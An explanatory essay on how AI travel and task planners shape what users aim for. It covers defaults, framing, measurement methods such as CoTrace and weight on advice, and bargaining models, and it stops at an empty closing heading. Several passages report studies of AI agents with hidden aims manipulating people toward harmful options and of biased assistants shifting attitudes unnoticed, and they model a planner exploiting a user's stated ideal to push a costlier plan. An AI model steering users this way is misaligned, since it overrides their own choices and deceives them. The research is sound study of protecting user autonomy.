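# Keeping objective-setting with people when AI proposes the plans

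## Objectives, plans and the ways a planner can shape what people aim for

An AI planner is a program that takes a request and produces a sequence of steps meant to fulfil it. Some planners are search algorithms that work through possible actions under fixed rules. Others are language-model agents that write an itinerary or a project schedule from a sentence of instructions. Few requests specify everything a plan needs, so the planner fills in the rest. Some of the choices it makes are about how to get something done, but others are about what is worth doing at all, and these can change what the person ends up aiming for. Researchers in automated planning, decision analysis and human–computer interaction have worked on ways to leave choices about what is worth doing to the person.

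### A relaxed day in the city

Suppose a visitor asks a travel planner only for "a relaxed day in the city". The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves choices for the planner to make. The first is what "relaxed" means, and published systems define it quite differently. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, gives a relaxed day full marks for pace if it has at most three attractions, a span of at most ten active hours and a rest block. In *Embark Now* (2026), which describes an itinerary planner, a simulated traveller asks for a relaxed pace and means a start around 9 a.m. with up to twelve hours of activities; the structured record for the same traveller lists the time preference as "normal-paced". Under the Trip+ rules, a twelve-hour span earns full marks on a moderate day and half marks on a relaxed one. When the user gives no hours, the planner in *ROAM* (2026)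 assumes a day from 08:00 to 20:00 and sixty minutes per visit. If the user hasn't named a hotel, it picks the best-rated candidate near the centre of the first day's stops.

A planner with defaults of this kind might return the following day.

| Itinerary entry | Choice behind it | End or means |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00, breakfast near the hotel | The day starts early | Either: a way to fit everything in, or the loss of the slow morning she wanted |
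| 09:30, cathedral, 60 minutes | A day in the city includes a famous sight | End; the visitor never mentioned sights |
| 10:45, walk along the river to the old town | On foot, not by tram | Either |
| 12:30, lunch at the best-rated restaurant nearby | Ratings outrank price and quiet | End: it weighs competing aims |
| 14:00, an hour in the park | A relaxed day has a pause in it | End, taken from the request |
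| 15:15, museum, with an advance ticket | Booking ahead avoids the queue | Means |
| 17:00, tram line 4 to the market | Line 4, not line 6 | Means |

Only the ticket and the tram line are clearly means to an end. The cathedral may be in the plan because of how developers score such systems. *TripScore* (2025), a scoring scheme for language-model travel planners, gives a plan credit for including iconic landmarks, whether or not anyone asked for them. It also checks pace and budget against the person's preferences, but it treats those checks as neutral when the request states no preferences, so the built-in criteria determine the score for a short request. Tuning a planner to such a score could lead it to add a cathedral to a day that the visitor hoped to spend in cafés.

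An objective, or end, is what the person wants achieved, including how she weighs competing aims. A requirement is the smallest condition on an outcome that someone can check on its own. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) counts "include a rest stop after lunch" as one requirement of a Manhattan itinerary. A hard constraint, such as reaching the station before the last train, is a condition every acceptable plan must meet. A soft goal, such as a table outdoors, is a condition the person would like met but may give up for another.

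Influence over ends is the difference a planner makes to the objectives a person adopts, as opposed to the means chosen for them. The finished plan alone can't show this difference. A visitor who comes home pleased with the cathedral may have wanted to see it all along. Identifying the planner's influence requires comparing what she aimed for with what she would have aimed for without the planner, or with another planner.

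### Why the line between ends and means moves

Decision analysts have standard terms for two kinds of objective. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) calls an objective fundamental if the person wants it for its own sake in the situation at hand, and a means objective if it helps to achieve something else. "Increase my knowledge" is a means objective for a student who studies only to earn a higher salary, but a fundamental one for a student who enjoys knowing things. Because the same words can describe either kind, the researchers did not try to separate the two in their experiments.

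Walking to the old town works the same way, because two visitors can type the same request for different reasons. A visitor who walks because the tram is crowded will gladly accept a taxi. For a visitor who came to see the streets, a taxi defeats the purpose of the day, even if the itinerary keeps every stop. A planner can also make the opposite mistake and treat a passing choice of means as an objective. Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017), in *Help me make a dinner! Challenges when assisting humans in action planning*, describe a cook who tells a planner to find a menu "without the cream sauce". The cook may never want cream sauces, or may just not want one tonight, in which case the planner would be wrong to record a standing dislike.

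*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing these relations explicitly. A "why" link would connect each goal to the broader objectives it serves, and a "how" link would connect it to the subgoals that achieve it. One activity can serve several objectives, as walking may serve exercise, sightseeing and saving money, so the goals form a graph that is not necessarily a tree. On this view, "means" and "end" describe a goal's position relative to its neighbours. The scheme would also record whether the person stated a goal or the system proposed it, because the two look alike once the person has accepted the plan. The paper argues for this representation but does not test it on users.

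### Four routes of influence

A planner can shape what a person aims for by filling in what the request left out, choosing which plans the person sees, describing the trade-offs, and setting what happens if the person does nothing.

Filling in is the route the itinerary shows most clearly. The visitor sees "08:00, breakfast" but not the interpretation of "relaxed" that put it there, so she has no particular reason to question it. If she accepts the day, she also accepts the aim of covering the main sights, which she did not start with.

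A planner's choice of which plans to show influences what people consider, even when they reject a proposal. In the dinner example, the cook turns down the cream sauce and the planner has to propose a replacement. It could offer a béchamel, which keeps the menu close to the previous version, or a sauce made with bought stock, which may be less work at the stove but adds a trip to the supermarket. Behnke and colleagues conclude that neither is correct in advance, since a similar menu is easier to remember but a simpler one takes less effort. Whichever sauce the planner proposes is the one the cook now considers. Offering several plans does not remove the problem, because a visitor who receives three different museum days can still choose only among museum days. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, a NASA paper on planning for the Mars rovers, argues that plans differ qualitatively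 when they rest on different assumptions, including how much each goal is worth, and the three museum days share the same assumption about that.

How a planner describes trade-offs matters because people rank options differently depending on how they are asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments in which preferences shifted with the wording of a problem and the form of the answer. In one, at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The first gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, people priced the second higher about 88% of the time, as did 87% of those who had chosen the first. The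 economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit this finding but reproduced it. The effect disappeared in later market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a person planning one Saturday does not face those conditions. A planner that asks which of two days the visitor prefers may therefore get a different ranking from one that asks what each day is worth to her.

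A default is whatever stands if the person does nothing. It is separate from filling in, although the two usually occur together. A planner could suggest the 08:00 start and leave the field blank until the visitor confirms it, or it could write 08:00 into the schedule and book the table. The suggestion is the same either way, but after the booking she has to act to get her slow morning back.

### Objectives that form during planning

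The evidence suggests that people do not start with a complete set of objectives, so they cannot deal with a planner's influence just by catching its errors. In the first experiment by Bond and colleagues, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school, a decision they had actually made recently. They listed every objective that mattered to them, then ticked the relevant ones on a list of 28. On average, they wrote down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. One in ten had not written down the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five.

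The researchers compiled that list themselves, and ticking an item takes little effort, so some ticks may reflect suggestion more than memory. Still, on average, four of each student's ten most important objectives had come up only through the list. The ambiguity between suggestion and memory is awkward for a planner, because a finished itinerary also suggests objectives.

Smith describes a more serious case than forgetting, in which people had not yet settled what they wanted. During the first year of the Mars Exploration Rover mission, geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to decide the next day's work. They wanted more measurements than time, energy and data storage allowed, and at first they had no clear idea of what was achievable or how much each goal was worth compared with the others. They found out by proposing options and examining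 them. Smith concluded that planning software should be used at this stage, before the goals are fixed, and that asking the scientists directly would work poorly because they might be unaware of some of their preferences.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give this process a formal model. Write *I*ₜ for the requirements a user has formed by turn *t* of a conversation, and *R*(*I*ₜ) for the refinements she has not yet formed but would adopt if they came up. The assistant's response *r*ₜ then updates the first set:

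*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ { *i* ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *i*) = 1 }

Here φ equals 1 when the response asks directly about refinement *i* or shows something that satisfies it. For example, a user who knows only that she wants a poem with an animal in it sees a draft about a dog and realises she wants a pet. The open question "what kind of animal?" would not have helped her realise this.

The researchers tested this with language models that simulated users. When they instructed one small model, Qwen3-8B, to help users discover their intents, it offered concrete options, and the share of intents discovered in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Given the same instruction, a Llama model of similar size mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its score in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The simulated users could not state a preference they had not yet discovered,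 so the result partly follows from the rules of the test.

In the model, the set *R* limits the assistant's influence over the user's ends. The assistant can affect which refinements come up and how soon, but it cannot add an aim to which the user was not already disposed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and form their intents entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over those intents. They also note that nobody can observe *R* in a natural conversation. Someone watching the visitor warm to the cathedral cannot tell whether the plan revealed an existing wish or created a new one.

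### Informing and steering

A planner informs when it supplies facts about what is possible and what would have to be given up, and the person revises her aims in response. Smith's example of an answer rover scientists need is that delaying an activity until 4 p.m. would push back later ones, so the rover could no longer photograph a certain rock in direct sunlight. In the dinner case, the cook learns that making fresh stock would leave the menu unfinished at serving time. Either message may lead someone to drop a goal, and few people would object. A planner steers when it changes the person's aims by means other than such facts, such as which plans it shows, how it words them or which one it makes the default.

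In practice, information about a plan's feasibility and drawbacks can also shape what people aim for. What is feasible depends on what the planner holds fixed. Suppose a planner suggests a museum for a visitor's day and then says, "There is no time for a long lunch." That is true only if the museum stays in the plan. The statement sounds like information, but it treats the planner's own soft goal as a hard constraint. Statements about drawbacks can also reflect the planner's priorities, because any plan has more consequences than a planner can usefully list, and choosing which to mention involves judging what matters.

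Slovic's account suggests a partial test for steering. Rational choice theory assumes that equivalent descriptions and equivalent ways of asking lead to the same preference. If two accurate and equivalent presentations of the same plans leave people with different objectives, something besides the facts influenced those objectives. The test can detect steering, but it cannot identify which presentation, if either, was neutral.

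Theoretical work has not identified that neutral point. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions so that the person's preferences can change and the AI system can affect them. It compares eight candidate definitions of aligned behaviour, and every one either permits influence that people may not want or is too averse to risk. A planner that avoided all influence would also have to withhold help that people need. The MBA students, for example, benefited from being reminded of what they cared about.

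Some reminders supply less content than others. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) compared several ways of getting people to list more objectives in three later experiments. Giving people category names increased the number of objectives without affecting their quality, as did warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better. Other aids, including sample objectives, helped less. A planner could use categories in the same way, asking the visitor about company, food or energy before showing her any itinerary.

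### Five designs and two questions

Designers have proposed several ways to let the person keep choosing the goals. A planner can show its assumptions, such as taking "relaxed" to mean three stops and a late start, so that the visitor can correct them. Molinaro and colleagues recommend this wherever an interpretation materially changes the direction of a plan. The planner can also show which goals conflict, such as the museum and a two-hour lunch. It can offer several plans instead of one, or require her to state her constraints before it proposes anything. It can also let her edit the plan before anything happens, as in mixed-initiative planning, where a person and a program both contribute and either can take the lead.

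Each design still leaves the planner some way to shape what the visitor aims for. If she is offered several plans, the planner still selects them, and a draft she can edit is still a default. If she states her constraints in advance, she may recall only about half of what she cares about.

For each design, it is therefore worth asking whether it measurably reduces the planner's influence over ends and how it affects plan quality, meaning how well the plan serves the stated objectives and how reliably someone can carry it out. The answers can differ. If the planner introduced the cathedral and the visitor accepted it without much thought, a plan that includes it scores well against her stated objectives despite the planner's influence on them. Fixed-goal studies, which give participants their objective at the start, can measure quality but not this kind of influence. The two outcomes may also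 affect each other. Molinaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Chi and others in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals, even when the AI's versions were equally relevant and better formulated.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for either measure. Behnke and colleagues want the user to feel that she and the planner reached the plan together, but a visitor can feel this even when the planner supplied the hours, the landmark and the pace.

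## How influence over goals is measured

Nobody can directly observe what goals a person would have chosen without an AI planner, so researchers have to estimate the planner's influence. Some use conversation records to trace who introduced each requirement. Others give people different advice and compare the goals they settle on.

### Tracing requirements through a conversation

Kim and colleagues' CoTrace is the most detailed method of tracing. It uses the log of a conversation between a person and an assistant to calculate how much each of them shaped the goals. Language models do the labelling.

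CoTrace represents a goal as a pair, *g* = (*o*, *R*). The outcome *o* is what the person and the AI are trying to produce, such as a one-day itinerary, and *R* = {*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ} is the set of requirements it should satisfy. A broad goal can contain narrower ones, as an itinerary contains a plan for the afternoon.

First, a model splits each message into actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting. It labels actions that propose a goal, a constraint or a new direction "shaper", those that carry out the work "executor", and the rest "other".

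A model then extracts the requirements from the conversation. A condition counts as a requirement only if someone states it outright and frames it as mandatory, the outcome would fail without it, and a reviewer could check it with a yes or no. The model also records when each requirement is created, revised or deleted, and which actions caused the change.

In the third step, the software looks for influence by comparing the turn in which a requirement first appeared with every earlier turn and keeping those whose meaning is similar enough. A judge model then labels the link between each remaining action and the requirement. Influence is direct if the action introduces, changes or justifies the requirement, and indirect if it only supplies context that later prompts someone to state it. For example, a draft with too many stops may lead a visitor to set a limit.

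Finally, CoTrace adds up the influence of speaker *p*, acting in role ρ, on requirement *r*:

*M*(*p*, ρ, *r*) = Σₐ **1**[role(*a*) = ρ] · *I*(*a* → *r*)

The sum runs over all of that speaker's actions *a*. The bracketed term equals 1 if the action has role ρ and 0 otherwise. The weight *I* is 5 for an action in the turn where the requirement originated, 4 or 5 for other direct influence, 1 to 3 for indirect influence and 0 for no connection. Adding the scores for all the requirements gives each speaker's total for the outcome.

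Suppose a visitor asks an AI planner to plan a day in the city. The planner drafts five stops and mentions that a shorter day is possible. The visitor replies, "No more than three stops." The planner answers, "Then the cathedral has to be one of them." The visitor adds, "I must be at the station by 19:00." A judge might label this exchange as follows.

| Requirement | Action | Speaker | Role | Weight |
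|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most three stops | Sets the limit | Visitor | Shaper | 5 |
| | Mentions a shorter day | Planner | Shaper | 2 |
| | Drafts the five-stop day | Planner | Executor | 3 |
| Cathedral included | Insists on it | Planner | Shaper | 5 |
| | Sets the limit, which forces a choice | Visitor | Shaper | 2 |
| At the station by 19:00 | States the deadline | Visitor | Shaper | 5 |

The visitor's shaping score is 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 and the planner's is 2 + 5 = 7, so the visitor's share is 12/19 (63%) and the planner's is 7/19 (37%). The table leaves out executor scores, which would increase with later actions that carry out the requirements.

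The draft has a weight of 3 because it prompted the visitor to limit stops, but the formula counts those points as execution, since drafting is an executor action. If they counted as shaping, the planner's share would rise to 10/22, or 45%. The totals also don't reflect how much each item matters to the visitor. The limit on stops contributes ten points to the table and the deadline only five, although missing the train might matter far more.

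### How far the scores depend on the judge

One member of the research team checked samples from 37 dialogues by hand and accepted 96.6% of 181 goals, 92.2% of 167 requirements and 95.1% of 184 influence labels. This shows that most of what CoTrace extracted was valid, but the check did not measure how many requirements it missed. Six of the nine incorrect influence labels credited the wrong speaker. In some of these, the user had named a broad goal and the assistant had worked out the concrete requirement, but the judge gave the user most of the credit, which understated the assistant's influence.

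Ten people also reviewed analyses of their own travel-planning chats. Their average agreement was above 4 out of 5 for the goals, the requirements and the influence labels. One participant objected that CoTrace gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the assistant's suggestions.

To see how much labelling errors mattered, Kim and colleagues added random errors to the judge's output, running 300 trials at each error rate. Even at a 30% error rate, the assistants' share of shaping moved by only 0.7 percentage points. But random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of dialogues, whereas a judge that regularly attributed the assistant's requirements to users would push every score in the same direction.

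Changing the judge made more difference. The researchers compared GPT-5.2, their default judge, with three other models. For each matched requirement, they took the actions that either judge had attached to it and calculated the share that both had attached. The average overlap with GPT-5.2 was 70% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, extracted about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

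The models agreed more closely when they all received GPT-5.2's requirements and redid only the influence labels. Their rank correlations with GPT-5.2 for the user's shaping contribution were 0.84, 0.82 and 0.63. The larger models broadly agree on which users did more of the shaping, but a specific figure, such as a planner's contribution of 37%, depends heavily on which model extracted the requirements.

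### Choices that nobody states

CoTrace would generally miss a choice that an agent makes without stating it. Its definition covers only goals that someone expresses in the conversation, and its instructions for extracting requirements exclude one-off decisions, implementation methods and the content of the plan. In the manual check, eight of the thirteen requirement errors came from treating part of the finished product as a requirement.

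In the itinerary example, the planner chose an 08:00 start, a cathedral and the best-rated restaurant. If the log contains only the visitor's request and the finished schedule, those choices are content. A strict application of the rules would not count them as shaping, although the planner decided most of what the day was for. The 08:00 start could have counted as shaping if the planner had written, "We must start at 08:00 to see the cathedral."

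Kim and colleagues found patterns of indirect influence, such as assistants adding setup instructions nobody requested. But CoTrace has little to count when an agent books a table through a tool call and never mentions the choice. The researchers also found that autonomous agents introduced a smaller share of requirements than chat assistants, and interpreted this as less initiative in shaping goals. Part of the difference could be that the agents stated fewer of their choices.

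Extracting every choice from the finished plan would create the opposite problem by counting means as goals. For example, it would count taking tram line 4 as a goal when the visitor only wants to reach the market. Someone would still have to decide which choices were about goals.

Soft goals are also hard for CoTrace to capture. Its instructions exclude conditions introduced with words such as "ideally" or "maybe" because they are not binding. A planner that persuades the visitor to care less about an outdoor table and more about a famous view has changed her objectives, possibly without either of them stating a requirement that CoTrace would record.

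Even a complete record would show only who said what. If the planner proposes a three-stop limit just before the visitor would have asked for one, CoTrace still credits the planner with that requirement.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists often measure how far advice moves a person's answer. They ask for an initial answer, give the advice and then ask for a final answer:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

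Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An AI system suggests 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The weight on advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. A final answer of 30% would give 0, 50% would give 1, and 25%, which moves away from the advice, would give −0.25. The measure is undefined when the initial answer equals the advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of this measure with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI system's predictions, which gave 560 assisted estimates. In each round, a ten-second countdown limited their time on half the images.

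Mean reliance on the AI was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' own earlier answers had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's predictions had a coefficient of 0.44. The assistance improved accuracy overall, but in 38 of the 560 cases, about 7%, an expert who started on the right side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side.

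The 0.51 comes from a formula that uses absolute distances:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This keeps every score between 0 and 1 but no longer shows whether people moved towards the advice or away from it. The pathologist who went from 30% to 25% after the AI suggested 50% now scores 5/30, or 0.17, as if they had moved slightly towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies generally used the original formula or trimmed its extreme values.

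The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI. An expert who ignored the predictions could still answer differently two weeks later, and the variant would count any such change as reliance. The statistical model keeps the direction of a change, but this only partly solves the problem because the experts and the AI examined the same images. A better second look could bring an expert closer to an accurate prediction even if the prediction had no effect.

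Weight on advice suits a judgement like the pathologist's because the person can give a number before and after the advice, and the adviser gives one too. The objective there, an accurate estimate, stays the same. A visitor who had never thought about the cathedral, however, has no initial answer to put into the formula, and the planner gives her a plan that does not state how much she should value sights compared with rest.

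A researcher could ask the visitor to divide 100 points among sights, food and rest, both before and after she sees the planner's schedule. Suppose she gives rest 50 points at first and 35 afterwards, and the schedule seems to reflect a value of 20. The weight on advice would be (35 − 50) / (20 − 50) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway toward the planner's value. But the researcher had to infer the 20 from the schedule. The researcher also cannot tell from this result whether the planner changed the visitor's mind, or whether she would have revised her points after any attempt to plan the day.

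### Randomising the planner's lean

A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to AI planners that favour different goals, and would measure people's own goals before and after. For example, one travel planner might favour famous sights and the other rest. Both would need to plan equally well and give the same facts about opening hours, prices and travel times. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of steering from the effect of better planning or different information.

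Suppose both groups initially give sights an average of 30 out of 100 points. Afterwards, the average is 45 in the group whose planner favours sights and 35 in the other. The averages rose by 15 and 5 points, so the estimated effect of the planner's bias towards sights is 15 − 5 = 10 points. The shared five-point rise may come from thinking about the trip, but it could also come from something the two planners have in common.

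*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect people's goals to differ depending on the proposals they see. It compares the target a user first states, *G*₀, with the target she endorses after an extended interaction, *G*ₜ. If people with similar starting targets reach different final ones after seeing different but equally plausible proposals, the interaction has helped form those targets. Randomly assigning people to see different proposals would test this directly.

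A 28-day experiment on AI conversation shows why both the comparison group and the first measurement matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the share of participants who preferred AI to a human for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. This overall rise hides a difference between the groups. The share rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among participants assigned personal conversations but fell slightly, from 20.2% to 19.0%, among those assigned non-personal ones. A survey taken only at the end would have shown a gap of 24.2 percentage points between the two groups, although their changes differed by 12.8 points.

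An early experiment with deliberately slanted AI systems measured their effect on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, randomly assigning them to write alone or with GPT-3 suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

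Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, but the assistants appeared to influence those answers too. The study could still compare group averages because it assigned participants at random, but it could not directly track how each person's opinion changed.

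Asking participants to list their objectives before they see an AI's plan is also a design meant to preserve their choices, so this first measurement could reduce the influence that researchers want to detect. One solution is to ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants beforehand.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a larger successor, reached a similar result in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The attitudes that participants expressed in their writing and in a later survey moved towards the AI's position, and most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. *Science Advances* published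 the journal version in March 2026, according to the citation in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after the task did not prevent the shift. Labelling a planner as having its own priorities may therefore do little to protect the visitor's priorities.

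Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to the full design. They randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral agent, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics. Participants rated four preset options in hypothetical financial or emotional situations before and after talking to the agent. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly at the start. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim agent, 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral agent.

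The experiment shows that an agent's aim can change what people prefer, and that people may not recognise the influence. In the emotional situations, 86.4% of participants found the hidden-aim agent helpful, almost the same as for the neutral agent. But the researchers supplied the options and decided which one was best. Participants could not reject all four or say that they wanted something else from the situation. Those who switched options may have changed their minds about which one works while keeping the same objective.

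Researchers also need to vary the interface to find out whether it protects people's objectives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants all talk to the same manipulative agent, but are randomly assigned to an ordinary chat or one that labels manipulative tactics. They evaluate the advice, learn about the agent's hidden incentive and then evaluate the advice again. Comparing the groups can show whether the labels make people more sceptical of this agent, but not whether they would also make people discount good advice, because the experiment has no benign agent.

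An experiment could vary both the AI planner's lean toward certain objectives and the interface. Suppose the lean shifts people's objectives by 10 points when they receive a finished itinerary, but by 4 when the interface shows the planner's assumptions. Showing the assumptions would then have reduced the lean's influence by 6 points. The researchers would also have to check the quality of the plans, because an interface that made people ignore every suggestion could reduce influence just as much.

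### Studies that assign the goal

Many experiments on human–AI collaboration cannot measure influence over goals because they assign the objective and measure only how well the work meets it. Kim and colleagues note that most methods for evaluating collaboration assume a fixed goal, especially those that use simulated users. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) objects to the same assumption in research on longer relationships with AI, since people's goals can change considerably over months.

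Giving every participant the same goal makes their plans easier to compare. If everyone has to plan a quiet day out for under $100, a researcher can check the price, the noise and whether the route is possible. But the researcher still scores each plan against that goal, even if an AI planner has persuaded someone to care more about museums than quiet. That person's score drops just as it would after a planning error, so the researcher can't tell from the score whether the person's goal changed.

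CoTrace's user study partly had this limitation. Participants planned a day for visiting parents and received a list of the parents' preferences, including a relaxed pace, little walking and famous landmarks. When a plan included a landmark, nobody could tell whether the participant would have wanted one without the list. The instructions also encouraged participants to consider their own preferences, which left some room for new goals, but the study did not record their objectives before and after the task.

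Simulated users raise the same difficulty when researchers write the users' preferences in advance, even if the users have not yet discovered some of them, as in DiscoverLLM.

A fixed-goal study can still show that people accept plans that break the conditions set for them. Suppose a participant approves an itinerary with more walking than the parents it was planned for wanted. She may have missed the problem, trusted the planner too much, or decided that the view was worth the walk, even though the parents' preferences were not hers to change.

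## What formal models say about approving, choosing and constraining

Economists have long studied bargaining in which one side writes the proposals and the other can only accept or refuse. Their models can show how far an approved plan may be from what the person wanted, and which rules bring it closer. They usually treat what each side wants as fixed, so they cannot show a planner changing someone's objectives.

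### Why a right to refuse is weak

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled local referendums on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law imposes a fallback, such as no spending or last year's budget. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. Because voters cannot propose a smaller budget, a majority will pass one that is larger than they would like, as long as they prefer it to the fallback.

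Romer and Rosenthal wrote only about public budgets, so applying their model to AI planners is an inference. Suppose a visitor would ideally spend $40 on a day in the city. Her planner favours a $100 day, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for fitting in paid attractions. If she refuses its plan, she has no day out and spends nothing. Her preferences are symmetric, meaning that spending $10 too much is as bad for her as spending $10 too little. Her satisfaction with a budget of *x* is then

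*u*(*x*) = −|*x* − 40|

Refusing leaves her $40 below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to $40 above it. The planner therefore proposes $80. She has every right to refuse, but the plan she approves is no better for her than staying at home. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, the example assumes that people approve a proposal when they are indifferent.)

More generally, a person with ideal *v* and a lower fallback *s* will accept any budget from *s* up to 2*v* − *s*. A fallback closer to her ideal therefore narrows the range of budgets she will accept. If the visitor has already planned a $30 day herself, refusing leaves her only $10 below her $40 ideal, so the planner cannot go above $50.

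Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this effect in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Their model predicts that districts with a small 1916 budget will spend more now, other things being equal, because rejecting the proposed budget would leave their voters worse off. It also implies that most voters can be better off if the official may levy some tax without asking them, since a modest guaranteed budget removes the threat of having no budget at all.

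### Caps and menus

Changing the rules of the exchange changes the result, even though the visitor and the planner want the same things as before.

| Design | Budget she ends up with | Distance from her ideal of $40 |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal; refusing leaves $0 | $80 | $40 |
| One proposal; refusing leaves her own $30 plan | $50 | $10 |
| One proposal under a cap of $50 | $50 | $10 |
| A menu of $79 and $80 | $79 | $39 |
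| A menu of $0, $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 | $40 | $0 |

With a cap of $50, the planner proposes $50. In this model, any cap between $40 and $80 becomes the budget, because the planner spends up to the limit. A cap of $90 has no effect, and a cap of $30 keeps spending below the visitor's ideal. To choose a good cap, she needs a fair idea of what she wants before she sees any plan. The cap also limits only spending, so the planner could stay under $50 and still fill her day with free sights she never asked for.

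Economists have studied limits of this kind in organisations, where a manager lets a better-informed employee choose within a permitted range. In Bengt Holmström's work, as described in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020), the manager allows a wider range when the employee's preferences are closer to hers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends this research to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. It finds that if more capable agents are also more biased, the designer does best to set one fixed range of permitted actions, because nothing the agent reports about itself will help. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if their values are almost perfectly aligned. For a particular set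 of problems, though, a capable agent with somewhat different values may still be the better choice.

A menu of $79 and $80 gives the visitor two options but saves her only one dollar. A menu with an option every $20 from $0 to $100 includes her ideal of $40. If her ideal were $50, the closest options would be $40 and $60, each $10 away. Nobody with an ideal between $0 and $100 would be more than $10 from an option.

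Alternatives help, then, when they cover the range of things a person might want, not merely when there are several of them. A menu *M* covers a range to within a distance ε if, for every ideal *v* in the range,

min |*v* − *m*| ≤ ε

where the minimum is over all the options *m* in the menu. Ten plans costing $71 to $80 leave the visitor at least $31 from her ideal, whereas two plans at $30 and $50 leave her $10 away. Kartik and colleagues explain what happens when a menu has a gap: a person whose ideal falls inside it chooses the nearer edge. She can therefore miss by as much as half the gap's width. The coverage condition itself is an inference from these models, and so is its use for AI planners.

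Five plans, costing $10, $30, $50, $70 and $90, are enough to come within $10 of any ideal budget between $0 and $100. If the visitor also cares about walking and about how busy the day is, and each has a scale of the same length, the same precision on all three takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 plans. Few people would read that many, so a planner has to leave most of them out.

### What the planner knows about her

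The planner in the example knows that the visitor's ideal is $40, whereas Kartik and colleagues study a proposer who has to guess the ideal. Suppose the planner knows only that people's ideals are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and wants to maximize average spending. If it offers only a $100 day, people with ideals of at least $50 accept and the rest refuse, so average spending is $50. If it lets people choose any budget up to $100, each person picks their ideal, and the average is again $50.

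The planner does better by offering the full range when low ideals are more common than high ones, and the visitor gets her $40 day. When high ideals are more common, it does better by offering only the $100 day, which she refuses. Kartik and colleagues also find that a proposer offers less choice when it expects the other side's preferences to be close to its own. This reverses Holmström's result, because the proposer here offers choice to avoid a refusal rather than to use the other side's expertise.

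This is a problem for designs that ask people to state what they want. If the visitor tells the planner that her ideal is $40, a planner with an aim of its own can infer that she will accept $80. A cap reveals something about her too, but it also limits the planner. The problem arises only if the planner's aim differs from hers, since a planner that served her stated ideal would propose $40.

### What the bargaining models leave out

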